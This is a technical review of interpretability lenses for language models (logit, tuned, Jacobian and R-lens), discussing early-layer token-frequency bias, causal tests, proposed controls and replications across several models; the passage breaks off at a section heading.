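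Researchers do not always need a lens that agrees more closely with the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used lenses to choose the layer at which to add a steering vector, a vector that pushes a model towards some behaviour. On Gemma-2-2B, the tuned lens raised a middle layer's score for geography prompts from 0.260 to 0.698, but it matched the logit lens at choosing a layer only for those prompts. The paper attributes this to the model's own output step, which decodes the added vector without any learned correction.

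### Does rising accuracy show a prediction in progress?

Belrose and colleagues interpret the readings as a prediction that the model refines layer by layer. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Blaine, of the AI company Noeon Research, doubts that the tuned lens shows this. Blaine argues that if each layer computes more useful features from the previous layer's, classifiers trained on successive layers will become more accurate with depth whether or not the model is refining a prediction.

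This is a fair criticism of the accuracy figures, which would look much the same in either case. However, some evidence for refinement doesn't depend on a trained map. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would increase the model's error most. A negative cosine similarity means that the update reduces the error, to a first approximation. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. It never exceeded 0.05 in size, but this is still far from chance. They treated a whole sequence as one vector with over 8 million dimensions, and only 5% of random pairs in that space had a cosine below −0.0006.

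So updates at all depths tend to help the final prediction a little. But they could do so by preparing information for later layers, in which case an early state could be useful without containing anything like a guess at the next token.

The readings also track how late in pretraining the model learned each question, which the translators are not trained on. For twelve multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing with the point in pretraining at which its answer to the same question had settled. Questions that the model learned late also tended to settle at late layers. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens in 8 of the 11 tasks for which they list both lenses. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens therefore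 picks up real differences in difficulty, although Blaine's classifiers might well do so too.

### Removing what the lens relies on

A trained map could predict the output well from features the model doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens's predictions and removed them from the model.

They define the influence of a direction u on a function f as

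influence(u; f) = average over h of D( f(h) ‖ f(h with u erased) )

Causal basis extraction finds the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The experiment then erases each direction from the model's hidden states at every position by setting the component along it to its average over the dataset. It runs the remaining layers and measures how far the model's real output moves.

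At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. If the lens exploited irrelevant features, we would expect some directions to affect the lens a lot but the model little, and none did. The model was slightly more sensitive than the lens, and erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

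The lens and the model can depend on the same direction in different ways. Erasing it might make "dog" less likely in the lens's reading but more likely in the model's output. A second test, on Pythia 160M, therefore compares how the two change. For each lens and layer, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions and, one token at a time, replaced the state's content along them with content from another, randomly chosen text. Because the model itself had produced this content, the altered state should remain fairly realistic. The resulting change in the lens's reading is the stimulus, and the change in the model's final output is the response.

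Let s(v) and r(v) be the changes in token v's log-probability in the lens and the model, each with its weighted average over the vocabulary subtracted. The stimulus-response alignment is

alignment = sum of π(v)·s(v)·r(v) / √( sum of π(v)·s(v)² × sum of π(v)·r(v)² )

Each token v is weighted by π(v), its probability in the model's unaltered output, so that thousands of rare tokens don't dominate the result. An alignment of 1 means the two distributions changed in the same proportions, 0 means the changes were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so a lens whose output changes ten times too much can still score 1.

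The tuned lens had somewhat higher alignment than the logit lens at every layer, but both had lower alignment at early layers than at late ones. Some decline is unavoidable, because the many layers after an early change can transform its effects in ways that no affine map reproduces. Even so, the test gives tuned-lens readings the least support at the layers where the logit lens most needs correcting. The correlation of 0.89 in the first test also comes from fairly deep in Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers.

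### Reading out the answer too early

The main objection to the tuned lens concerns its training target, the model's final output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find that the lens tends to "skip ahead" to this output and miss the steps in between. They tested several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. For one prompt, the answer is "red" and the unstated intermediate step is "Mars". The logit lens returns uninterpretable fragments below layer 58, and above that it shows "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards.

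They then assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept in advance, and measured how often each lens ranked that concept among its top tokens at any layer. The tuned lens did worse than even the logit lens. It found almost none of the concepts in two of the sets, where the model's next token was a full stop or a line break. Yet it predicted the model's output better than the other lenses at every depth.

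Both results follow from what the matrix can learn. The final state is the early state plus later updates, and some of those updates are predictable from the early state. Suppose the predictable part is B·h(l) plus a constant. The best linear estimate of the final state then uses the matrix

A(l) = I + B

where I is the identity. Part of B may re-express information that the layer already has in the directions the output step uses, which is the correction that motivated the matrix. Another part may anticipate conclusions that the model reaches only later. The loss can't separate the two, because it compares only outputs.

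For example, suppose that layer 5 of a model represents only that the next token should be a colour, and that layer 20 determines which one. In the training text, the model's answer is "red" in 60% of such cases and "blue" in 40%. The best reading at layer 5 is then 0.6 for "red" and 0.4 for "blue" in every case. This reading has no marginal bias and is calibrated. But someone who looks at a single grid in which the answer is "red" would see "red" from layer 5 upwards and conclude that the model had determined the colour by then, although nothing at layer 5 distinguishes the "red" cases from the "blue" ones.

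Belrose and colleagues give a partial reply when they explain their choice of loss. Because the target is the model's own output, training doesn't reward the translators for learning anything that the model hasn't learned. If a model represents "Australia" but not its capital, a probe trained on correct answers could learn to turn "Australia" into "Canberra" by itself, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model represents the capital. Distillation largely rules this out. It doesn't rule out the error in the colour example, because there the answer is in the model's output and the only mistake is about when the model arrives at it.

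The causal tests don't rule this out either. If the direction that signals a colour is erased from layer 5, "red" becomes less likely in both the lens's reading and the model's output. The lens could pass both tests because it and the model depend on the same feature and their outputs change in a similar way. Passing shows that the lens relies on information the model uses, but not that the model has already computed the result the lens displays. The translator's form reduces this risk somewhat, because an affine map can weigh information that is linearly present in the state but can't carry out a calculation of several steps.

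How far a tuned lens skips ahead also seems to vary. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* uses one to trace how a 12-layer model completes a phrase containing "best of times" with "worst". At layer 5, the output of one feed-forward unit decodes to "opposite", an intermediate step that is neither in the phrase nor the answer. But a unit at layer 3 already promotes "worst", which ranks first only in layers 9 to 11. The early "worst" could be the beginning of the model's answer or a prediction added by the translator, and the lens alone can't distinguish the two.

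Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, show that the tuned lens's readings can contain more than the answer, even though its translators are trained to imitate the output. They asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere, and recorded the tuned lens's logits for "yes" and "no" across the layers. Classifiers trained on these logits recovered much of the information about the image, including properties the question hadn't mentioned, such as the object's size and material. But this extra information is little help to someone reading a grid, who sees only "yes" or "no".

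The tuned lens may have a different problem at the earliest layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the learned matrix is effectively the identity, and that removing the offset made the tuned lens's readings almost the same as the logit lens's. The translator can't be deriving "red" from hints in the hidden state at these depths, because it only adds a constant. The researchers conclude that the lens "is ignoring the input" there. This is true of the correction, but the full reading still includes h(l). However, if the offset is much longer than the part of h(l) that varies with the context, the reading will hardly change from one text to another.

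The same may not hold in other models. A useful test would be to remove the offset in GPT-2 Small and see how much of the rise from 3% to 9% remains. If most of it disappeared, the first-layer gain would be a correction for the missing average update, and the learned matrix would have recovered little about the text. It is safest to interpret tuned-lens readings in general much as FAR and EleutherAI do, as estimates of the best prediction one can make from a layer's hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, likewise describes both the logit lens and the tuned lens as primarily estimating the token the model is likely to predict next. On that interpretation, "red" at layer 38 is a good forecast of what Sonnet 4.5 will output, but it doesn't show whether the model has identified Mars yet.

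## Whether early layers really guess frequent tokens

At early layers, the tuned lens often returns "the", a comma or another very common token. The model itself may start with a prediction based on token frequency. Alternatively, an early hidden state may contain little information the lens can use, so the lens outputs the average frequencies its translator learned in training.

### The guess-then-refine account

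The idea of an early guess goes back to *interpreting GPT*, which first described the logit lens. It calls GPT-2's simple early predictions "shallow guesses", which give way to better ones in later layers. These guesses were words of the right part of speech or register, so they already depended on the context.

In October 2025, researchers proposed a more specific account called "Guess-then-Refine", which they revised in March 2026. They argue that early layers have too little contextual information to predict the next token, so these layers produce frequent tokens as statistical guesses, which later layers replace with tokens that fit the text.

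The researchers applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. To make prompts, they cut paragraphs from English Wikipedia at a random word boundary and kept the text before the cut if it had at least 15 characters. The shortest prompts, such as "Volume production", were two words long. They ranked the tokens in each model's vocabulary by frequency and divided them into four buckets: the 10 most frequent, the next 90, the next 900, and the rest. At each layer, they counted how often the lens's top token came from each bucket.

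At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the top readings, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early readings later changed to a different token. Much of this change follows from the drop in the top ten's share, since a fall from 75% to 33% requires at least 42 of every 75 such readings, or 56%, to switch to a token outside the top ten.

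The researchers also tracked the rank of the model's eventual prediction from layer to layer. Function words such as "the" and "of" reached the top ranks earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia-6.9B gave a three-token answer to a factual question, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the later layers determined which one ranked first.

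These results don't all equally support the claim that early layers guess frequent tokens. A lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the unigram distribution would rank "the" first at every layer, so it would also make function words look like early predictions. It wouldn't raise the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions, so that result does show that the readings reflect something about the prompt. But the letters rise over the first half of the network, and the claim is about the first few layers. For Llama 3-8B on a sentiment question, the first layer's top tokens include an opening bracket, "and" and "to", and "positive" appears only in the second half of the network.

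### The logit lens gives the opposite result

The researchers repeated the count on Pythia-6.9B with the logit lens. This time, most of the top readings in early layers were tokens outside the thousand most frequent. Averaged over the prompts, the logit lens also gave frequent tokens much less probability in early layers than the final layer did, and this gap closed with depth.

The logit lens therefore does not always favour frequent tokens. It can in GPT-2, where the offset in the final normalisation raises their scores, but early readings in Pythia-6.9B have the opposite bias. This agrees with Macocco and colleagues' measurements on the larger Pythia 12B, where the last layer seems to supply part of the boost for common words.

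The researchers attribute the result to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers and to the size of the last bucket. The size matters a lot because Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a lens that picked tokens at random would pick one outside the top thousand 98% of the time. The count alone doesn't show whether the lens strongly favours a few rare tokens or returns arbitrary ones.

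If "guess" means what the model would output without its remaining layers, Pythia-6.9B's early guess is usually not a frequent token. Early layers could still encode a guess in a looser sense, along directions that the output step doesn't use. The tuned lens would then be converting that guess into a form the output step can use. But the tuned lens could also have added the preference for frequent tokens itself, since they dominate the readings only after it has changed the hidden state.

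### What a lens returns when it learns nothing

If the hidden states at some layer contained no information about the next token, the best the tuned lens could do would be to return one fixed distribution in every context. Its training loss would then consist of missing information, which is the same for any fixed distribution, and miscalibration, which is zero only if the distribution equals the model's marginal distribution. Training would therefore push the lens towards the marginal distribution, which is close to the unigram distribution of average token frequencies.

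The translator can produce a fixed reading by setting its matrix to zero, which leaves only the offset b(l):

reading = softmax( W_U · norm( b(l) ) )

An offset can't match the marginal distribution exactly, but training would still make the lens fit the most frequent tokens fairly closely, because each token's error counts in proportion to its probability.

A lack of information also makes frequent tokens the top reading more often. For example, suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.8 in three of ten contexts. In each of the other seven, it gives 0.8 to a different noun and 0.1 to "the". Averaged over all ten, "the" gets 0.31 and each noun about 0.08. A lens that can't distinguish the contexts returns these averages every time, so its top token is "the" in all ten, although the model's final choice is "the" in only three. This happens even though the lens is unbiased, and the model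 need not have guessed "the" at any layer.

Even when a translator is trained on the model's own output, as in Belrose and colleagues' work, it can learn token frequencies from that output even if the layer it reads doesn't represent them. This is because the model has learned how often each token occurs, and its output reflects those frequencies.

On its own, however, this explanation predicts too little variety. A lens that had learned nothing would return the same top token in every context. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" is only the second most frequent top reading in early layers, so the lens must be using something in the hidden states to choose between tokens. The current token is the obvious candidate, because the state begins as its embedding. For example, "the" is more likely than a comma after "in".

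The accuracy figures for GPT-2 Small also suggest that the lens gets little information from the state at first. According to the guess-then-refine paper, "the" makes up about 4–5% of the text for all its models. If the share in Balogh's Wikipedia text is similar, always answering "the" would be correct at least as often as the tuned lens at the embedding (3.5%). The rise to 9.0% after the first layer is harder to explain unless the lens uses some information from the state. In one of Balogh's examples, the lens correctly predicts "Lincoln" after "Abraham" once the first layer has run. "Lincoln" is not a frequent token, but it often follows "Abraham".

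### Two checks on the lens

The guess-then-refine researchers considered the possibility that the lens had created the preference for frequent tokens, and they tested for it in two ways.

The researchers first averaged the probability that each lens gives to every token in Pythia-6.9B over the prompts, then compared these averages with the final layer's. The tuned lens's averages matched the final layer's, but the logit lens's averages for frequent tokens were far lower in early layers. The researchers concluded that the tuned lens doesn't place extra probability on frequent tokens.

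This is correct for the averages, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because any well-fitted lens should come close to matching the average frequencies. The lens in the ten-context example matches them perfectly while reading nothing, and a lens that reads a lot would match them too. The check rules out a badly fitted lens that overrates "the" everywhere, but it doesn't show where the matching frequencies come from.

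The second check changed the training because the researchers worried that frequent tokens dominate the KL divergence, so the translators might learn to decode only those. They trained new translators for Pythia-6.9B and cut the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, which reduced its weight to roughly that of a token ranked between 101 and 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top reading in early layers, and they took this as evidence that the preference reflects the content of the hidden states.

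Suppose they multiplied the term for "the" in each divergence by 0.001. If the lens could set every token's probability freely, the best reading would then be proportional to w(v)·p(v|x), where w(v) is the weight of token v. In a context where the model gives "the" 0.8, the best reading would give it

0.001 × 0.8 / ( 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.2 ) ≈ 0.004

A lens with complete freedom would almost never return "the", even if the hidden state made it obvious that "the" came next. The state's containing "the" is therefore not enough to explain why the lens still returns it. The result suggests that the translators couldn't easily lower the score of "the" without lowering the scores of other tokens, or that training stopped before they had done so. The masking may also have worked differently and kept the score of "the" from being updated at all.

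The check makes it unlikely that "the" ranks high only because its own term dominates the loss. But the lens could still have learned to favour frequent tokens as a group, because the other nine tokens in the top bucket kept their full weight. Macocco and colleagues found that a small set of dimensions in Pythia 12B raises the scores of common words together. If Pythia-6.9B has similar dimensions, a translator that learned to raise "of", "and" and the comma through them would also raise "the", whatever the hidden state contained.

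The researchers also argue that an artefact of the loss would appear at every layer, because they trained all the translators with the same loss. Frequent tokens dominate only in early layers. This would be evidence against a lens that favours frequent tokens regardless of its input, but not against one that defaults to them when its input is uninformative. Later layers contain more information about the next token, so such a lens would default to frequent tokens less often there.

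### Training a lens on uninformative states

A more direct test would train a second set of translators, as a control, on hidden states that can't contain the output they are paired with. One version replaces every hidden state at a layer with the same vector, such as their mean. Another keeps the real states but pairs each with the model's output from a randomly chosen position. Everything else, including the loss and the number of training steps, stays the same. If the real lens's early readings are hardly closer to the model's output than the control's, the early hidden states contain almost nothing the lens can use.

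Researchers who train probes on hidden states already use controls of this kind, following a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences. On a task with nested brackets, its control probes averaged about 24% accuracy, which is what position alone gives, while the real probes reached 100%. The difference shows that training alone doesn't explain the real probes' accuracy.

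*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a finer control that shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so that a control probe can learn each position's success rate and nothing else. For the tuned lens, one could similarly shuffle the model's outputs among positions with the same current token. The lens could then learn what usually follows each token but nothing about the earlier text. If translators could fit any reading, the versions would compare as follows:

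| What the lens trains on | Best reading | Top token |
|---|---|---|
| A constant state | The model's average output | Always the same |
| Real states, outputs from random positions | The model's average output | Always the same |
| Real states, outputs shuffled among positions with the same current token | The average output after that token | Fixed for each current token |
| Real states with their own outputs | The best prediction from the state | Varies with what the state contains |

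The difference in divergence between the constant-state lens and the same-token lens would measure how much knowing the current token helps. Any further drop with the real pairing would come from context.

*Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (2024) trained small controllers to decide which layers of OPT-350M to skip. Controllers that received the token's hidden state did not perform significantly better than controllers that received a fixed input. These controllers were not lenses, but a trained lens might also do well without using the hidden state, so a constant-input control is worth running.

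Nobody seems to have published this control for the tuned lens, although it would take little compute to run. Gurnee and colleagues found a nearly constant correction in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weak evidence of a fallback in that model, but they don't report whether it favours frequent tokens.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025), which studies predictions based only on the current token, reports the closest published experiment. Chang and Bergen fitted a tuned lens to the raw input embeddings and found that its surprisals correlated with those of a bigram model at above 0.90. A surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, and a bigram model predicts from how often each token follows the current one. A translator can therefore turn the identity of the current token into something close to a bigram prediction without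 any help from the layers. Balogh's 3.5% suggests that not every tuned lens comes this close to a bigram model at the embedding. The correlation may also overstate the match, because frequent next tokens have low surprisal under a unigram distribution too.

Chang and Bergen's other results give more support to the idea that early layers really make predictions. They searched trained models for a small subset of parameters that produces bigram predictions when all other parameters except the embeddings and normalisation are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, a subset containing 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters reached a correlation of 0.959 with bigram surprisal, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The largest share of these parameters was in the first layer's feed-forward block. Removing the subset from the full model badly damaged its predictions, whereas removing a random subset of the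 same size and distribution across the model had almost no effect.

They also fitted a linear map from each layer's states to the final states, and measured each map's rotation by the angles of its eigenvalues. In GPT-2 Large, the median rotation fell from 70.5 degrees at the embedding to 46.3 after the first layer. The first layer thus partly turns the current token into a prediction of the next.

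However, a search for subnetworks has a weakness similar to a trained lens's, since it can assemble a prediction from parts that the model doesn't normally use that way. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks with high bigram correlations even in randomly initialised models, particularly after they inserted trained embedding and unembedding matrices. The concentration in the first feed-forward block was also present before training. The removal experiment is stronger evidence because it tests the full model.

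Even so, a bigram prediction differs from the guess that the guess-then-refine account describes, because it depends on the current token. For example, it favours "Lincoln" after "Abraham". When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram parameters, the model's text degenerated into repetitions of a single frequent token. This suggests that a model can fall back on frequency alone when it loses information about the current token, but they observed the fallback at the final output, not in an early layer.

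## Reading early layers with the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) computes the Jacobian lens's matrix for each layer by measuring how small changes to the hidden state affect the model's later output. The lens has no training target, unlike the tuned lens, which can learn token frequencies from the outputs it is trained to match.

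### From a derivative to a reading

Entry (i, j) of the Jacobian matrix is the rate at which entry i of the final hidden state changes when we make a tiny change to entry j of the hidden state at layer l. A change at position t can affect the final state at t and, because attention carries information forward, at every later position t′.

A single Jacobian depends on the text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, over the positions t in each text, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

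J(l) = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The lens multiplies the hidden state by this matrix, then applies the model's own output step:

JacobianLens(h(l)) = W_U · norm( J(l)·h(l) )

If J(l) is the identity matrix I, this is the logit lens. The final state is the early state plus all later updates, so the derivative at a single position is

∂h(L)/∂h(l) = I + derivative of the later updates

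The logit lens drops the second term. The Jacobian lens keeps the average of that term and adds the effects on later positions. At the last layer no updates remain, so the two lenses agree.

The method varies slightly in practice. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. The published code also skips the first 16 positions of each text, which Petrowitsch and colleagues say have atypical statistics.

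### A rotated feature and a missing constant

Take a model with two dimensions and two tokens, "cat" with output vector (1, 0) and "dog" with output vector (0, 1), and ignore the normalisation. The layers after l turn every state by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The Jacobian of a rotation is the rotation itself, and it is the same in every context, so averaging loses nothing. For the early state (1, 0.2), the readings are:

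| Logits from | "cat" | "dog" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1 | 0.2 | "cat" |
| Jacobian lens | −0.2 | 1 | "dog" |
| Model | −0.2 | 1 | "dog" |

The Jacobian lens cannot correct for a missing average update, however, because the derivative of a constant is zero. In the "Garland" example, the later layers add (2, 0) in every context. Their Jacobian is the identity, so the Jacobian lens returns "Garland" wherever the logit lens does. The tuned lens can fix this error with its offset, which the Jacobian lens lacks.

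A bias towards fixed tokens can remain in Jacobian-lens readings. If the hidden states at layer l have mean μ, every reading contains the same contribution J(l)·μ, whatever the text. Subtracting μ from each state first would remove this contribution, but it would also hide anything that all contexts share.

### What the lens estimates

The tuned lens predicts the next token, while the Jacobian lens estimates which tokens a hidden state disposes the model to say, now or later, across a wide range of contexts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, explains the difference with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models tend to retrieve "basketball" as soon as they reach "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". A prediction of the next token would leave out "basketball", but a lens that also counts later positions can show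 it.

The reviewer attributes most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens to later positions. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of it restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

The review also suggests why the Jacobian lens should show less of what later layers compute than a lens fitted to outputs does. A derivative measures the effect of making the concept very slightly stronger, which is too small a change to set off much further processing.

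This argument depends on the later layers being nonlinear. If they only multiplied each state by a matrix M and added a constant, the ideal tuned lens and the Jacobian lens would both use M, and if M turned "Mars" into "red", both would skip ahead to "red". *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout more generally, with deviations where the layers are nonlinear or the hidden states don't follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Whether the Jacobian lens shows intermediate steps in a real model therefore needs to be tested.

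### Comparisons with the older lenses

On Gurnee and colleagues' "Mars" prompt, where the tuned lens skips ahead to "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". In all six of their sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens ranked those concepts higher than the logit lens or the tuned lens did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The Jacobian lens beat both older lenses even when it was averaged over only ten texts.

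On the two-step questions, erasing the direction that the Jacobian lens assigns to the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the direction from either of the other lenses, measured by KL divergence. The Jacobian lens's directions are thus closer to the ones the model uses.

The order reverses for predicting the model's next token. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at this, with a higher divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", which is reasonable given what the lens is for. But this result also makes the lens a poor tool for finding the layer at which a model settles on its next token.

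These comparisons reveal little about early layers, because a lens scored a success if the concept appeared among its top tokens at any layer.

### The first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues locate the readable content in Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. They describe readings from roughly the first third of the layers as noisy and largely uninterpretable. The lens's top tokens there almost never match the model's next token, and no small group of tokens scores far above the rest. The same top token also recurs at neighbouring positions no more often than it does when the positions are shuffled. This comparison wouldn't detect a token that ranks first at every position, because such a token would recur just as often after shuffling.

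The vectors that the lens assigns to different tokens also lie in a small part of the available space at these depths, which can itself produce a token bias. In the extreme case, J(l) has rank one and maps every state to a multiple of one vector a. After normalisation, only a and −a remain, so the lens has only two possible readings for any text. Real early matrices are less extreme, but the fewer directions their outputs span, the less a reading can vary with the text. Petrowitsch and colleagues met a similar problem when they used the lens to decode differences between the weights of two models, where the lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

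The noise may mean that the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that they contain such content in a form the lens can't decode. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open, but they ran one experiment that doesn't rely on the lens. They blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the hidden state shifted gradually with the blend. From about 38% of depth onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

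Something changes in the model at about the depth where the readings become clear, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty. When the researchers used an unblended country name, the name began to appear in the Jacobian lens's readings after only a few layers. The lens can therefore recover at least the current input token well before 38% of the model's depth.

### Why the average can fail

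An average derivative is informative only if the derivatives from different contexts agree. Suppose the later layers rotate a state by 60 degrees in half of all contexts and by −60 degrees in the other half. The average is half the identity matrix, so after normalisation the Jacobian lens gives the same reading as the logit lens, and that reading is wrong in every context. With rotations of 90 and −90 degrees, the average is zero and the Jacobian lens gives no reading.

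Early layers are more exposed to this because more text-dependent processing lies between them and the output. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured the effect in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model. At 39 layers from the output, the lens's top token matched the model's only 2% of the time, and the averaged matrix had a relative size of 0.46, compared with 1 for the identity.

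Yet when given a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the same matrix still brought out a specific concept, "Italy", which the prompt never mentions. Wang and Reid conclude that averaging cancels most of the state but preserves a few meaningful directions that the texts share. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) likewise describes the lens as favouring directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A feature that later layers use differently from text to text can therefore disappear from the readings even if it is important to the model.

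Nonlinear processing can hide a feature too. If later layers use only the square of some entry x, the derivative is 2x, which averages to zero when x is distributed symmetrically around zero, although x affects the output in nearly every context.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe one remedy, a variant called the J++-lens. It sorts the hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the results with weights. The weights come from tasks with known intermediate steps, and a cluster that gives incoherent readings can get a negative weight. This improves the matrix but relies more on labelled examples than the original lens does.

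### A cleaner backward pass

*R-Lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers evidence that some of the noise in early layers comes from the Jacobian lens itself. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards through every later layer, and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens keeps the averaging but simplifies the backward calculation, for example by treating the number that each normalisation divides by as a constant.

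The change makes some concepts readable much earlier. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens shows it only at layer 14. At "Jordan", "basketball" appears at layer 4 instead of layer 20. The R-lens also returns far fewer unrelated tokens in early layers. Many of its remaining early readings resemble the current token, such as "fifth" at "fourth", or a Chinese token meaning "of color" at "color".

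To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers erased them on 30 two-step questions. Erasing the R-lens's directions in the first half of the layers reduced accuracy much more than erasing the Jacobian lens's, except in two of the smaller models. The early layers of the other models therefore contain content that affects the answer but that the ordinary Jacobian lens misses.

However, the striking examples are all facts about the word the model has just read. They show that a model can look up "Japan" from "sushi" within a few layers, but not that it has drawn conclusions from the wider text. The R-lens also had no advantage in the smallest models its designers tested, and *U-Space* (2026), which uses Jacobian-lens directions to study uncertainty in language models, found no early-layer improvement on its own task.

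### The failed replication on GPT-2

The self-described beginner who measured the effect of GPT-2's final offset also compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, using the same 60 prompts and the same measure, the rank of the token that the model went on to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. At the remaining layer, the median ranks differed by one place. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens's median rank was in the thousands, while the logit lens's never went above 43.

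This metric scores a lens on how well it predicts the next token, which the Jacobian lens isn't built to do. The Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens on this kind of measure in Sonnet 4.5, so the GPT-2 ranks don't contradict the original results. To judge whether the lens is usable at long range, Wang and Reid test whether it ranks a known concept well above chance and whether changing the concept's direction changes the model's behaviour. They reject agreement with the final output as a test of this.

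Without the offset, the Jacobian lens's median rank at layer 0 worsened from 2,759 to 40,992. Random ordering would give about 25,000, so the lens was systematically ranking likely next tokens low. J(l)·μ can produce a constant bias toward rare tokens, which would have this effect.

A second test is stronger evidence against the Jacobian lens because it is closer to the lens's purpose. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the beginner scored both lenses on the tokens one to five positions further ahead. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). However, many upcoming tokens in ordinary text are commas and function words, and neither test measures whether a lens reveals an unstated intermediate concept. The replication therefore shows that the Jacobian lens predicts GPT-2's text badly, but not whether it reveals the model's intermediate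 steps.

The implementation seems sound, since its derivatives matched direct measurements of small changes to the network. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Skipping the first 32 positions of each text helped much more, improving the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still did better at every layer. The large improvement from skipping these positions suggests that a few unusual ones at the start of each text had dominated the average.

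### Replications on Qwen models

Results on Qwen models are more favourable and come from tests closer to the original ones. A replication in the invited review, on Qwen3.6-27B with a lens averaged over 25 texts, reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words. The two-step questions gave weaker support, because swapping the direction of the final answer changed the output more than swapping the direction of the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate, perhaps because of experimental error or because the model is less capable than Sonnet 4.5.

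*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, tests both lenses on a much smaller Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. The Jacobian lens again recovered more intermediate concepts than the logit lens, but the gain was mostly in the middle of the network. Neither lens recovered much on the hardest tasks. On rhymes, the Jacobian lens scored 0.039 and the logit lens 0.031, where 1 is perfect.

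The Qwen and GPT-2 experiments differ in model family and size as well as metric, so they can't show which difference accounts for the disagreement. Testing GPT-2 on intermediate concepts would separate the effect of the metric from that of the model, if prompts can be found on which GPT-2 takes the intermediate step.

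## False conclusions the bias produces and how to test for them

Researchers use logit-lens readings of early layers to estimate where events happen in a model, such as the layer at which it retrieves a fact or reaches its final answer. Token bias can shift these estimates by many layers.

### Echoes of the current token

Suppose a model whose early-layer lens readings echo the input is given the question "Which is larger, the Sun or the Moon?" The lens shows "Sun" at the position of the word "Sun" from layer 0. Anyone who searches all positions for the first appearance of the answer will find it there, before any layer has compared the Sun and the Moon. A doubled word, as in "she had had enough", misleads even someone who looks only at the right position, because the echoed token is also the correct next token.

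nostalgebraist's "plasma" text contains a trap of this kind. Someone who looked above the first "plasma", where the input token keeps a good rank, would date the prediction of the second one far too early.

The design of the prompt can rule this mistake out. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked Llama-2 to repeat a Chinese word and ended each prompt with an opening quotation mark, so an echo would show the quotation mark rather than the answer. In the first half of the layers, the lens gave the answer almost no probability, even though the word appeared a few tokens earlier in the prompt.

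### Unreadable layers

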